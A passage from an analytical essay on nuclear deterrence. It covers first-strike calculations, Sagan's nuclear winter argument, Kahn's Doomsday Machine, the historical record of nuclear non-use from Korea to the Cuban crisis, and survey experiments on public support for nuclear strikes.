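With B at 1 and s at 10 percent, the threshold is 19 percent when C is 9, 10.9 percent when C is 99 and 10.1 percent when C is 999. It never falls below s. A leader who thinks the enemy is 10 percent likely to strike, and that a surprise attack would leave only a 5 percent chance of retaliation, does better by attacking, however terrible nuclear war would be. (This ignores the chance of settling the crisis by talking, and counts only the leader's own losses.)

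Weapons that can survive an attack raise q and so remove the temptation to strike first, because the enemy can hit back just as hard. Slantchev points out that each side therefore benefits when the other's weapons are safe from attack. For the same reason, a good missile defence could make a crisis more dangerous by making its owner more willing to take risks.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, warned in 1958 against assuming that a nuclear balance stays stable automatically. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he complained that Western analysts imagined attacks that would suit the West, as if Soviet planners would be "bumbling or, better, cooperative". He judged a deterrent by whether enough of it would survive the attack a competent enemy would choose. Missile submarines have since made it much easier for a deterrent to survive,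 but Waltz's claim that a small arsenal is enough still depends on the arsenal being hard to find.

### Why states kept competing

If neither side can win a nuclear war, a government whose retaliatory force is safe has little reason to seek more or better weapons. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union sought them for decades. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), and Brendan Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), treat this as evidence against Jervis. The United States built missiles accurate enough to destroy silos and worked hard to track Soviet submarines. Soviet leaders worried about how much of their force would survive.

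Lieber and Press argue that building and keeping a secure retaliatory force is harder than the nuclear revolution thesis implies, and that better sensors and more accurate missiles are making it harder still. A government that has reached stalemate must work to preserve it and may hope to escape it. Green adds that many American leaders thought the nuclear balance affected everyday politics and that their country's technology gave it an edge. On both accounts, governments behaved as if catastrophe was uncertain and they could do something about it.

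Jervis knew about the competition. In a 1984 book he had called American nuclear strategy illogical because it treated nuclear weapons like ordinary ones. He thought the planners were trying to escape a fact they could not change. Others who accept his thesis blame the competition on pressure from the armed services, arms manufacturers and voters. But the thesis is hard to refute if every case that does not fit is called a mistake. Calling these cases mistakes also means accepting that leaders do not reliably understand what Jervis thought should restrain them.

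A government can seek a nuclear advantage and still be afraid to attack. Suppose that years of spending on accurate missiles and submarine hunting would cut the damage from retaliation by 90 percent, lowering C from 999 to about 100. The threshold would rise from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. The government might think that worth the money in case war came anyway, and still never choose to start one. The arms competition is strong evidence against Jervis's prediction that nuclear advantage would stop mattering to governments. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that even a small chance of catastrophe deters an attack.

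The critics' case is strongest when one side's arsenal is small. An attacker that could destroy nearly all of it and shoot down the rest might reduce both q and C to nearly zero. Slantchev thought in 2014 that the United States could still do this to North Korea, which made any crisis there more dangerous.

### Sagan's unanswered first strike

Carl Sagan argued in 1983 that a large nuclear first strike could ruin the attacker even if the other side decided not to retaliate. His article, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, appeared alongside the first nuclear winter findings.

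The United States then had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400. Each also had bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. Sagan allowed two or three warheads for each target and calculated that a convincing first strike would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. He estimated, very roughly, that 500 to 2,000 could set off a climatic catastrophe. Smoke from the attacker's own strike might therefore destroy its harvests "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger". The wind might carry that smoke back to the attacker in ten days.

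The attacker now also has to estimate w, the probability that the strike alone would ruin its own climate. It escapes ruin only if the victim does not retaliate and the strike does not ruin its climate, so its chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − w). Suppose q is 0.5 percent and C is 99. Going by retaliation alone, the attacker should go ahead. If it also thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Sagan is right, its chance of ruin rises to about 1.5 percent, and it should hold back. Leaders only have to think that the science might be correct, and the climate risk is the same however timid they believe the victim to be.

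Nuclear winter can deter attackers only if they know about it, and Sagan relied on scientists in both countries to publicize the findings. His argument is weakest for a limited strike on missiles, where a nuclear winter is least certain. The amount of soot depends on what burns, so no fixed number of warheads is enough to cause one. Sagan acknowledged that farmland and brush surround many American silos, and he relied on fires at other targets nearer to cities and forests. An attacker that avoided those targets might put little soot into the stratosphere. A nuclear winter is more likely to follow an attack on cities, which is also the attack most likely to provoke retaliation.

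Sagan considered whether a government might keep its attack below the climatic threshold, hoping that the victim would not dare to push the total over it. He thought this would be foolish, because there were too many targets to destroy within that limit. The victim would keep much of its force and might expect further attacks if it did nothing. It could retaliate immediately against a few cities, or wait several months for the smoke to clear and then fire all its remaining weapons.

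Sagan was more worried about weapons designed to avoid causing a nuclear winter. Accurate warheads of one to ten kilotons that burrowed into the ground before exploding could destroy silos with little fire. Romero concluded in *Nuclear winter* (1984), a RAND study, that such warheads might eventually make it possible to fight a nuclear war without a nuclear winter. Sagan feared that an opponent would see them as preparation for a first strike. Fear of a nuclear winter could therefore lead a government to design weapons it would be less afraid to use.

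### How strategists replied to Sagan

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress in March 1985 that the possible climatic effects of nuclear war only strengthened the case for preventing it. He saw no need to change American strategy. Malhotra and Jaworek report in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (2023) that the White House science adviser called Weinberger's submission "mostly mush".

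J. J. Gertler, a RAND analyst, had reached a different conclusion two months earlier in *Some policy implications of nuclear winter* (1985). He accepted that a severe first strike could hurt the attacker as much as the victim, or more. But Sagan's argument applies to whoever would use nuclear weapons first, and in Europe that might well have been NATO, which relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. According to Malhotra and Jaworek, Gertler warned that the Soviet Union might attack with conventional forces, betting that fear of a nuclear winter would stop the United States from using nuclear weapons.

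Other strategists mostly saw nuclear winter as support for what they already believed. Rueter and Kalil found that hawks used it to argue for missile defences and for new weapons that would do less harm to the environment. Doves used it to argue for arms control or disarmament.

Another common reply was that nuclear war was already so terrible that a nuclear winter would add nothing to deterrence. In *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, an essay from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023) call this illogical on one level, because it matters greatly whether hundreds of millions of people die or billions. They are right about the moral difference, but C measures only what the attacker cares about, and many of the additional dead would live in countries that had no part in the war. A ruler who is indifferent to foreigners and already expects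 to lose the capital and most of the army may not find the larger war much more frightening.

Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people might live over the next ten million years, and that extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. A leader who shared that view would consider almost any chance of retaliation too high to justify an attack. Few leaders, however, are likely to give future generations that much weight.

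Scouras and colleagues expect the risk of an all-out war to fall if both sides fear a nuclear winter and each knows the other does. But they think each side might also become more confident that a small nuclear war would stay small, since neither would want to risk a larger one. That confidence could make it easier to fire the first weapon.

Scouras and colleagues found no nuclear state that appears to have changed its war plans to account for nuclear winter. The former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev claimed in 2000 that the idea had been "a great stimulus" to act, but they found little evidence from the time that it contributed to the large Soviet arms cuts. Leaders may still have privately feared a nuclear winter, but their restraint since 1983 only weakly supports Sagan's argument, because the older fear of retaliation would explain it just as well.

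### The Doomsday Machine

Sagan wrote that the superpowers had built a Doomsday Machine without noticing. The phrase comes from Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, who imagined such a device in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would bury a device capable of killing everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device.

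Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. Nothing could be more frightening than the doomsday machine, and nobody could call off its retaliation. An enemy who understood how it worked would have no reason to think it was a bluff. It would cost less than large armed forces, and Kahn was willing to assume that engineers could prevent coding errors and other accidents. In the formula, q is close to 1 and C is as large as it can be, so no prize would justify an attack.

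Kahn objected that the Doomsday Machine could not be adequately controlled. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill "too many people" and kill them "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Giving leaders a switch would not satisfy him either, because he did not think governments would pay to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

The formula for the attacker does not count what the owner of the deterrent loses if an attack comes anyway. Suppose that an ordinary deterrent has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and that the resulting war would kill 100 million people. The expected toll is 1 million deaths a year. Now suppose that a Doomsday Machine cuts the chance of failure to 0.1 percent but kills all 8 billion people if it fails. The expected toll rises to 8 million deaths a year, even though war is ten times less likely. These probabilities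 are invented, but in general, making a war 80 times as deadly saves lives on average only if it also makes the war more than 80 times less likely. That is hard to achieve because each increase in C has less effect than the one before.

Sagan drew a similar conclusion about the real arsenals. He thought that the prospect of nuclear winter made a deliberate first strike less likely, but he did not want to keep enough weapons to cause a nuclear winter, because a computer fault, a miscalculation or a leader's madness could still start the war. He called for cuts of more than 90 percent, which he thought would leave enough weapons for ordinary deterrence. He also saw that a government could instead move its missile silos into cities and forests, so that any attack on them would start enormous fires. He expected governments to reject the idea, much as Kahn had found that nobody wanted his machine.

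Kahn's second device was meant to deter much more than a nuclear attack. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts, and a computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. He expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and publish its own list. The first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine.

Kahn's third device, the Homicide Pact Machine, would destroy only the two countries at war. He thought that it had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form, and that the idea was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. Mutual vulnerability between the United States and Russia resembles this pact, except that a person has to order the retaliation. The victim can still choose not to make the catastrophe worse, which gives the attacker a reason to hope that the order will never come.

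## Eighty-one years without nuclear use

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Nuclear-armed states have lost wars since then, some against enemies without nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain restraint in those wars, so scholars have looked for other reasons.

### Rival explanations

Fear of retaliation best explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after the late 1950s, when American cities became vulnerable. Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, accepts this but lists cases that it does not cover. The United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991. Britain used none against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan. (Russia has so far fought in Ukraine without them.)

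Tannenwald explains non-use by a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using the weapons is wrong. Citing non-use as evidence of the taboo would be circular, so she looks at what officials said in private. Officials who cared only about practical considerations would have discussed targets, stockpiles and escalation. If the taboo mattered, some would also have said that using the bomb was wrong, or that other people would think so. Tannenwald claims that the record cannot be understood without the taboo, but not that the taboo explains most of it.

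T. V. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, prefers to call non-use a tradition. In Paul's account, leaders hold back because using the bomb would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. This reasoning doesn't require a moral objection, and leaders can break the tradition if they decide that using the bomb is worth those consequences.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) separates two moral objections, the belief that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves and the belief that killing civilians is wrong. A small, accurate warhead fired at a remote base would violate the taboo but might kill few civilians, so someone who objects only to killing civilians might accept it.

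The political scientist John Mueller thinks that nuclear weapons were mostly unnecessary. Crediting them with preventing a third world war assumes that one would otherwise have happened. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Mueller argues that the Second World War had already made another such war look appalling, and that both superpowers were content with what they had won. Stalin also knew how much American factories could produce, because the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks during the war. A Soviet army that overran Western Europe would have faced a long war against the American economy, with or without the bomb. In a later Cato Institute article, *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller argues that in smaller wars, conventional weapons can destroy most targets just as well.

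Mueller cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found that the war plans of the Soviet Union and its allies all assumed that NATO would attack first. This is good evidence that Soviet leaders did not intend to invade Western Europe. It is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons played no part in this, since leaders who feared the weapons enough might never have considered an invasion. The Hudson Institute's *Why Worry*, a hostile review of Mueller's work, asks whether so many leaders can have been deluded about the value of the bomb. They might have been, since leaders who thought the weapons useful would have spent money on them even if there was no war to prevent.

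### Korea

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and that November a large Chinese force threatened the American-led army with disaster. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 but had little ability to strike the United States. American leaders worried at first about provoking Soviet intervention, but they did not expect Moscow to risk a global war so soon.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, gave President Harry Truman practical reasons not to use the bomb. They thought the stockpile was too small to use in Asia when Europe mattered more, and they saw few good targets in Korea. They also worried that if the bomb was not decisive there, it would deter less elsewhere. Other officers disagreed, and in March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group told the American commander that there were many large targets, although his forces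 were badly prepared to hit them. Tannenwald notes that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find suitable targets and those who opposed it tended to find none, so their military judgements may have depended partly on how they already felt about the bomb.

State Department officials were more concerned about world opinion. In a memorandum of 8 November 1950, one of them warned that an atomic attack would horrify the world even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombing, because people saw the bomb as a "peculiar monster". Three weeks later Truman gave reporters the impression that he was actively considering using the bomb, and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, hurried to Washington to discuss it.

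Truman's advisers also considered destroying a large dam on the Yalu River, between North Korea and China. The air force chief of staff flew there and dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, which left only a small scar. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would work, and Truman refused to use one. Lack of military need cannot explain that decision. But the story comes from the later recollections of Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state. Truman may also have been avoiding a wider war with China as much as obeying a moral rule. He later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

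Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, is a better test of the taboo because he wanted to be free to use the bomb. The stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, and smaller battlefield weapons were available. Declassified records show that his National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times that spring. In February, Eisenhower suggested the area around Kaesong as a good target. On 31 March, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles said that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb", and wanted to change that opinion because the country was spending so much on weapons it could not use. Part of Dulles's remark remained secret until December 1996.

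These records are the best evidence because Eisenhower and Dulles were speaking privately and resented the constraint, so they had little reason to invent it. But they were worried about what other people thought, and did not themselves believe that using the bomb was wrong. Their reasoning fits Paul's tradition better than a strict taboo. Tannenwald accepts that the taboo mattered to these two men mainly because of the political damage that breaking it would do.

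They might have used the bomb anyway. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks collapsed. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, for its own reasons. Nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented a casual decision to use the bomb and so left time for the war to end.

In Vietnam, American leaders had plenty of nuclear warheads and suitable targets, including ports, bridges and airfields. Bundy, who had advised Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation counted for "very little, if at all". Leaders did fear that a nuclear attack would bring China into the war, and that the United States might then need to use more nuclear weapons to stop the Chinese army. The Joint Chiefs saw less danger of this than civilian officials did. Vietnam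 is therefore evidence against explaining non-use by fear of retaliation alone, but it is consistent with fear of escalation. The moral objection to nuclear weapons had also grown stronger by then, which Tannenwald, in a later article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces partly to a worldwide protest movement.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The United States refrained from using nuclear weapons in Korea although it had little fear of retaliation. In October 1962, when it discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, both sides had much to fear. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for a week, partly by pressing newspapers to hold their stories, and during that week he settled on a naval blockade. Martin Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that one draft of Kennedy's televised speech announced that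 air strikes had already taken place.

Fear clearly affected what both leaders did next. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack the missile site if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had written to him the day before, comparing the crisis to a knot that both sides were pulling tighter. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, urged Khrushchev to strike the United States first if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev refused, and told Castro afterwards that such a strike would have started a thermonuclear world war. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

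But fear had not kept either leader out of the crisis. Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* calls it a scandal that they came so close to nuclear war over relatively minor gains. Fear also could not protect them from dangers they did not know about. Americans learned only in 1992 that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons during the crisis, for use against an invasion. Because the weapons were secret, they could not deter an invasion, and the Joint Chiefs were still recommending one on 28 October. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that the Soviet troops would almost certainly have used the weapons if the United States had invaded.

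On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member whose story became public in 2002, the captain thought that war might have started and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him out of using it. In Nautilus's version, two officers wanted to fire and a third, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed it. Historians can be confident that the torpedo was aboard, but these accounts rely on memories and do not establish how close the crew came to firing it.

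Another U-2 pilot got lost over the Arctic that day and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to escort him home. The two groups of fighters never met, but because of the crisis the American planes carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and in practice each pilot could decide whether to fire. The air force had armed them in case it had to stop Soviet bombers, so a precaution against nuclear attack had created another way for a nuclear war to begin.

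The participants disagreed about how dangerous the crisis had been. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred, and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon thought there had been no real risk. At the time, none of them knew about the submarine's torpedo or the battlefield weapons. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missiles, attributed the peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck". McNamara also believed that both sides had "lucked out" (Hatfield 2013, *Luck in war*).

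In *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* (2023), Weiner thinks luck explains much of the wider record of non-use. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs that she thinks probably should have exploded. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Weiner writes that a different officer would probably have started a nuclear war. This is too strong, since his superiors would still have had to believe the report and decide to retaliate. An explosion at Goldsboro would have been a terrible accident but not an act of war. Even so, the more often non-use depended on a faulty bomb or on which officer was on duty, the less credit deterrence deserves. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Benoît Pelopidas warns that people who overlook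 such cases become too confident that leaders can control a nuclear crisis.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

On 10 October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". Later that autumn Pentagon officials briefed him on American plans for nuclear war, and he recalled in his memoirs that parts of the briefing resembled the film. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech calling for talks with the Soviet Union.

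The diary is strong evidence that the film upset Reagan, but there is much less evidence that it changed his policy. The film seems to have strengthened a fear he already had. He had said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he had proposed a missile defence in March 1983 because he disliked relying on retaliation. In the diary entry about the film, he concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

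The most vivid warning for Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, was the explosion of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor in April 1986. He said on television that the accident had shown what an abyss nuclear war would open, and in the same speech he extended a halt to Soviet nuclear tests. The speech is better evidence than his claim in 2000 about the influence of nuclear winter, because he gave it at the time, though he was also trying to win over foreign opinion. But he had already proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986, and the cost of the arms race gave him another reason to want cuts.

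Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986, and the following year they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. Fear probably helped bring them to those talks. But neither man is known to have come close to ordering a nuclear attack, so their case is better evidence of why leaders reduce their arsenals than of why they do not use them.

### What 81 years can prove

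Suppose that every year since August 1945 had the same chance p that some state would use a nuclear weapon in war, and that what happened in one year did not affect the next. The chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear use would be

(1 − p)^81

If the chance of nuclear use were 3.6 percent every year, the chance of going 81 years without it would be about 5 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, the record therefore rules out only yearly chances above about 3.6 percent (exactly, 1 − 0.05^(1/81)).

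| Yearly chance of use | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 19% | 64% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |

Eighty-one years without nuclear use are only about twice as likely if the yearly chance of use is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent. So someone who was unsure between those figures should still be unsure, even though the lower one implies a fairly safe half-century and the higher one implies a serious risk of nuclear use.

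The real chance has not been constant. Only one state had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now, and October 1962 was far more dangerous than most months. The 3.6 percent figure is therefore an upper limit on the average chance over the period, and the chance in particular years could have been much higher. The years are also not independent. The Cuban crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct communications link in 1963, which may have made later crises safer. The calculation also has a selection bias, because a large enough nuclear war would have left fewer people to make it. Finally, it covers the use of even one weapon, so it does not give the chance of a general war.

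Hellman counts near misses as well as wars. He compares each year to a coin toss, and thinks we can learn something about the odds when a coin wobbles on its edge before landing safely. He estimates the risk that deterrence will fail at around 1 percent a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He considers 10 percent too high because the world has survived so long. He considers 0.1 percent too low because it implies about one failure every thousand years. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about fifteen crises, and he doubts that the world would survive them all.

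Hellman's estimate of 1 percent a year is possible, but it depends heavily on judgements about how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. One such crisis in 66 years is a rate of 1.5 percent a year. If each had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, the lower of Kennedy's odds, the yearly risk from these crises would be about 0.5 percent. With Bundy's odds of one in a hundred, it would be 0.015 percent. Smaller crises and accidents would add to either figure.

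### Has deterrence already failed?

Ward Wilson (2008), in *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that people count the successes of deterrence too generously and overlook its failures. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from challenging the West over Berlin in 1948. Nuclear weapons did not bring the United States victory in Korea or Vietnam, or the Soviet Union victory in Afghanistan. The failures Wilson finds most striking are attacks on nuclear-armed states by states without nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982.

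Wilson argues that the supposed successes of deterrence are impossible to verify. There is no record of a Soviet or American attack that leaders planned, agreed on and then abandoned for fear of nuclear retaliation. He compares crediting deterrence for the peace to crediting garlic for the absence of vampires. He also doubts that threatening cities works. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities with conventional and incendiary bombs in 1945 without forcing a surrender, and he sides with historians who think the Soviet declaration of war did more than Hiroshima to end the war.

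Many of these cases count against a theory that few defenders of deterrence hold. Winning in Vietnam or Afghanistan would have meant forcing an enemy to give up, which is compellence rather than deterrence. Deterrence did fail in 1973 and 1982, but the attackers had limited aims. Egypt and Syria wanted to recover territory that Israel had captured in 1967, and Argentina wanted some islands 13,000 kilometres from Britain. The attackers could reasonably doubt that Israel or Britain would use nuclear weapons over such stakes, and Tannenwald adds that the taboo may have made them more confident. Wilson replies that the Israeli case is especially hard to dismiss, since Arab spokesmen had repeatedly denied Israel's right to exist and Israel might have taken any attack as a threat to its survival.

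His comparison with the bombing of Japan is also weaker than it looks. A government already fighting for its survival may endure terrible losses before it surrenders, but that does not mean a government at peace would start a war in which it expected to lose its cities within hours.

Weiner warns against explaining away every failure of deterrence. If its defenders decide only after an attack that it was too small to count, no evidence could prove them wrong. They need to specify beforehand which attacks a nuclear threat should prevent. The attacks of 1973 and 1982 suggest that such a threat does not reliably prevent limited conventional attacks. Wilson concedes that deterrence has never clearly failed to prevent a nuclear attack, and he accepts that large arsenals made both superpowers more cautious. He thinks that if nuclear weapons have any use, it is to prevent nuclear attack, and that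 a small force able to survive a first strike would be enough.

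## What survey experiments and war games show

The historical record cannot show what leaders would have done if they had known more about the effects of nuclear war. Survey experiments test the effect of such knowledge more directly, by giving different information to randomly chosen groups of people and comparing their answers. In war games, players act as the leaders of countries in an invented crisis and often explain their choices afterwards.

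### A poll about nuclear winter

In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) tested whether learning about nuclear winter changes support for nuclear retaliation. The online panel poll covered 1,500 people in the United Kingdom and 1,500 in the United States. Half the people in each country first answered questions about what they knew of nuclear winter and how they thought most victims of a large nuclear war would die. They then spent a minute looking at two graphics that gave estimates from Xia's famine study, with a note that scientists dispute the scale of the effects. The other half skipped this part.

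Everyone then read two invented news stories. In the first, Ukraine fires 40 missiles deep into Russia. In the second, Russia explodes three 15-kiloton nuclear weapons over a largely rural part of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Respondents rated their support for several responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

Fewer than one in five people in either country supported a nuclear strike, and fewer than one in twenty supported it strongly. Support was lower among those who had seen the graphics.

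| | Supporters who saw no graphics | Supporters who saw the graphics | Difference | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 3.6 points | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 2.9 points | 15% |
| Both | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) | 3.3 points | 2% |

Ingram's main findings swap the figures that the summary gives for the two countries. The table follows the summary because its figures fit the totals Ingram gives elsewhere, which are 292 supporters in the United Kingdom and 290 in the United States.

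The last column comes from comparing each difference with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the share of all respondents who supported a strike, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The standard error is about 2 percentage points in each country. By the usual 5 percent standard, a difference must be about twice that size to be significant, and neither country's is. Ingram calls all the main findings significant, which is wrong for these two. Combining the countries reduces the standard error to 1.4 points, and the difference of 3.3 points is then significant. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 points.

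In the summary, Ingram emphasises a much larger effect, a fall of about one third in support for a strike among those who back the party in power in each country. Among American Democrats, the number who supported a strike fell from 96 to 66. This fall of 30 is larger than the fall of 27 for the whole American sample because support among the other Americans rose slightly, from 62 to 65. The result for Democrats is significant on its own, but researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some large differences by chance. Among British Conservatives, support fell from 38 people to 27, which is just short of significant.

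### What the graphics added

The poll cannot show that the prospect of famine changed people's minds. The graphics also gave figures for direct deaths, which might have been enough on their own. The questions before the graphics could also have had an effect by making people think about how they might die. Ingram asked respondents how much the risk of famine had influenced them, but did not publish the answers.

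Participants who saw no graphics were still warned about escalation. The first news story quoted an invented professor who said it would be incredibly hard to keep a limited nuclear exchange from becoming an all-out war. Participants also read that some of the responses risked a broader nuclear war. Ingram therefore measured what nuclear winter adds to an existing fear of escalation.

Knowing about nuclear winter seems to add only a little to people's reluctance to support a nuclear strike. In Ingram's poll, almost four-fifths of the people who saw no graphics did not support a strike, and few of them are likely to have known much about nuclear winter. Only 3 percent of British respondents and 7.5 percent of Americans said they had a good understanding of it from recent media, and slightly more remembered it from the 1980s. Most of the reluctance must therefore have come from something else.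 This fits Bundy's view that the prospect of losing even one city is enough to restrain a leader, although Ingram's respondents were not leaders and had no decision to make.

### Vivid harm and the risk of retaliation

Information about a single attack can also reduce support for nuclear use. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) summarises two survey experiments that the political scientists Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells ran with representative samples of Americans in 2018. Support for a nuclear strike fell in the experiment that gave people vivid information about what nuclear and conventional weapons do to a city and its inhabitants, and also in the one that made the risk of nuclear retaliation explicit.

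The vivid information made people more sympathetic to the civilians under attack and less inclined to hold them responsible for their government's actions. But it also made people think about what such a strike would do to themselves and their own country, so the experiment does not cleanly separate moral objections from fear.

Respondents were more willing to support a strike the president had decided on than to decide on one themselves. Vivid information reduced their support for the president's decision as well. Koch and Wells concluded that the United States has a fragile tradition of non-use rather than a taboo. Without the vivid information, substantial numbers of Americans, and sometimes a majority, were willing to use nuclear weapons.

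None of this required anyone to believe nuclear war would end the world. Peace Science Digest, whose publishers want to abolish nuclear weapons, advises campaigners to describe burned flesh and overwhelmed hospitals as well as abstract totals. That may be good advice, but Koch and Wells did not compare their descriptions with global famine estimates, so their study and Ingram's don't show which kind of information has more effect.

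### When Americans prefer the bomb

Ten years before Ingram's poll, Press, Sagan and Valentino found in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. They described a possible strike on an al-Qaeda weapons laboratory in Syria and asked people to choose between nuclear and conventional weapons. When both were equally likely to succeed, relatively few people preferred nuclear weapons. When the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and the conventional one 70 percent, a small majority preferred the nuclear strike, according to Washington Monthly's report on an early version of the study, *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011). Support for the nuclear strike rose further as the gap in success rates widened.

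A small majority supported nuclear use in one study and a fifth of respondents did in the other, probably in large part because al-Qaeda had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while Russia has thousands. Ingram's respondents could also support several responses at once, so they could choose a nuclear strike without giving up a conventional one. The comparison suggests that fear of a larger war restrains the public more than dislike of the weapon does.

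Other surveys have found weaker public opposition than expected. Carnegie Mellon University's *Could "No Nukes!" Be a Historical Artifact?* describes a 2021 survey by the political scientist Joshua Schwartz, who concluded that policymakers had long overestimated how strongly Americans would object to nuclear use. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian public support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries has stayed stable since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Support does not seem to have risen in response to years of official threats, or fallen because Russians are living closer to a possible nuclear war.

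More recent evidence suggests that dislike of the weapon itself does matter. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) surveyed 1,046 Americans in January 2023 about hypothetical military strikes. The type of weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success varied at random, so the survey can separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of the damage it does. Civilian deaths mattered most. But when deaths and effectiveness were the same, people liked nuclear strikes least, even less than chemical and biological ones. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon even if it was less effective or killed more people.

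Both results can be true, since people may dislike nuclear weapons in themselves and still choose them when the military advantage is large enough. How people rank nuclear weapons against other weapons is less certain. Allison and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found a stronger aversion to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones.

### Which arguments survive a debate

Most survey experiments give people information that nobody contradicts, but in a real crisis, supporters of a nuclear strike would argue back. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, therefore tested several arguments against nuclear use, alone and alongside opposing arguments. They expected an argument to work best if people had not already considered it, it concerned something they cared about, and it remained persuasive after they heard the other side.

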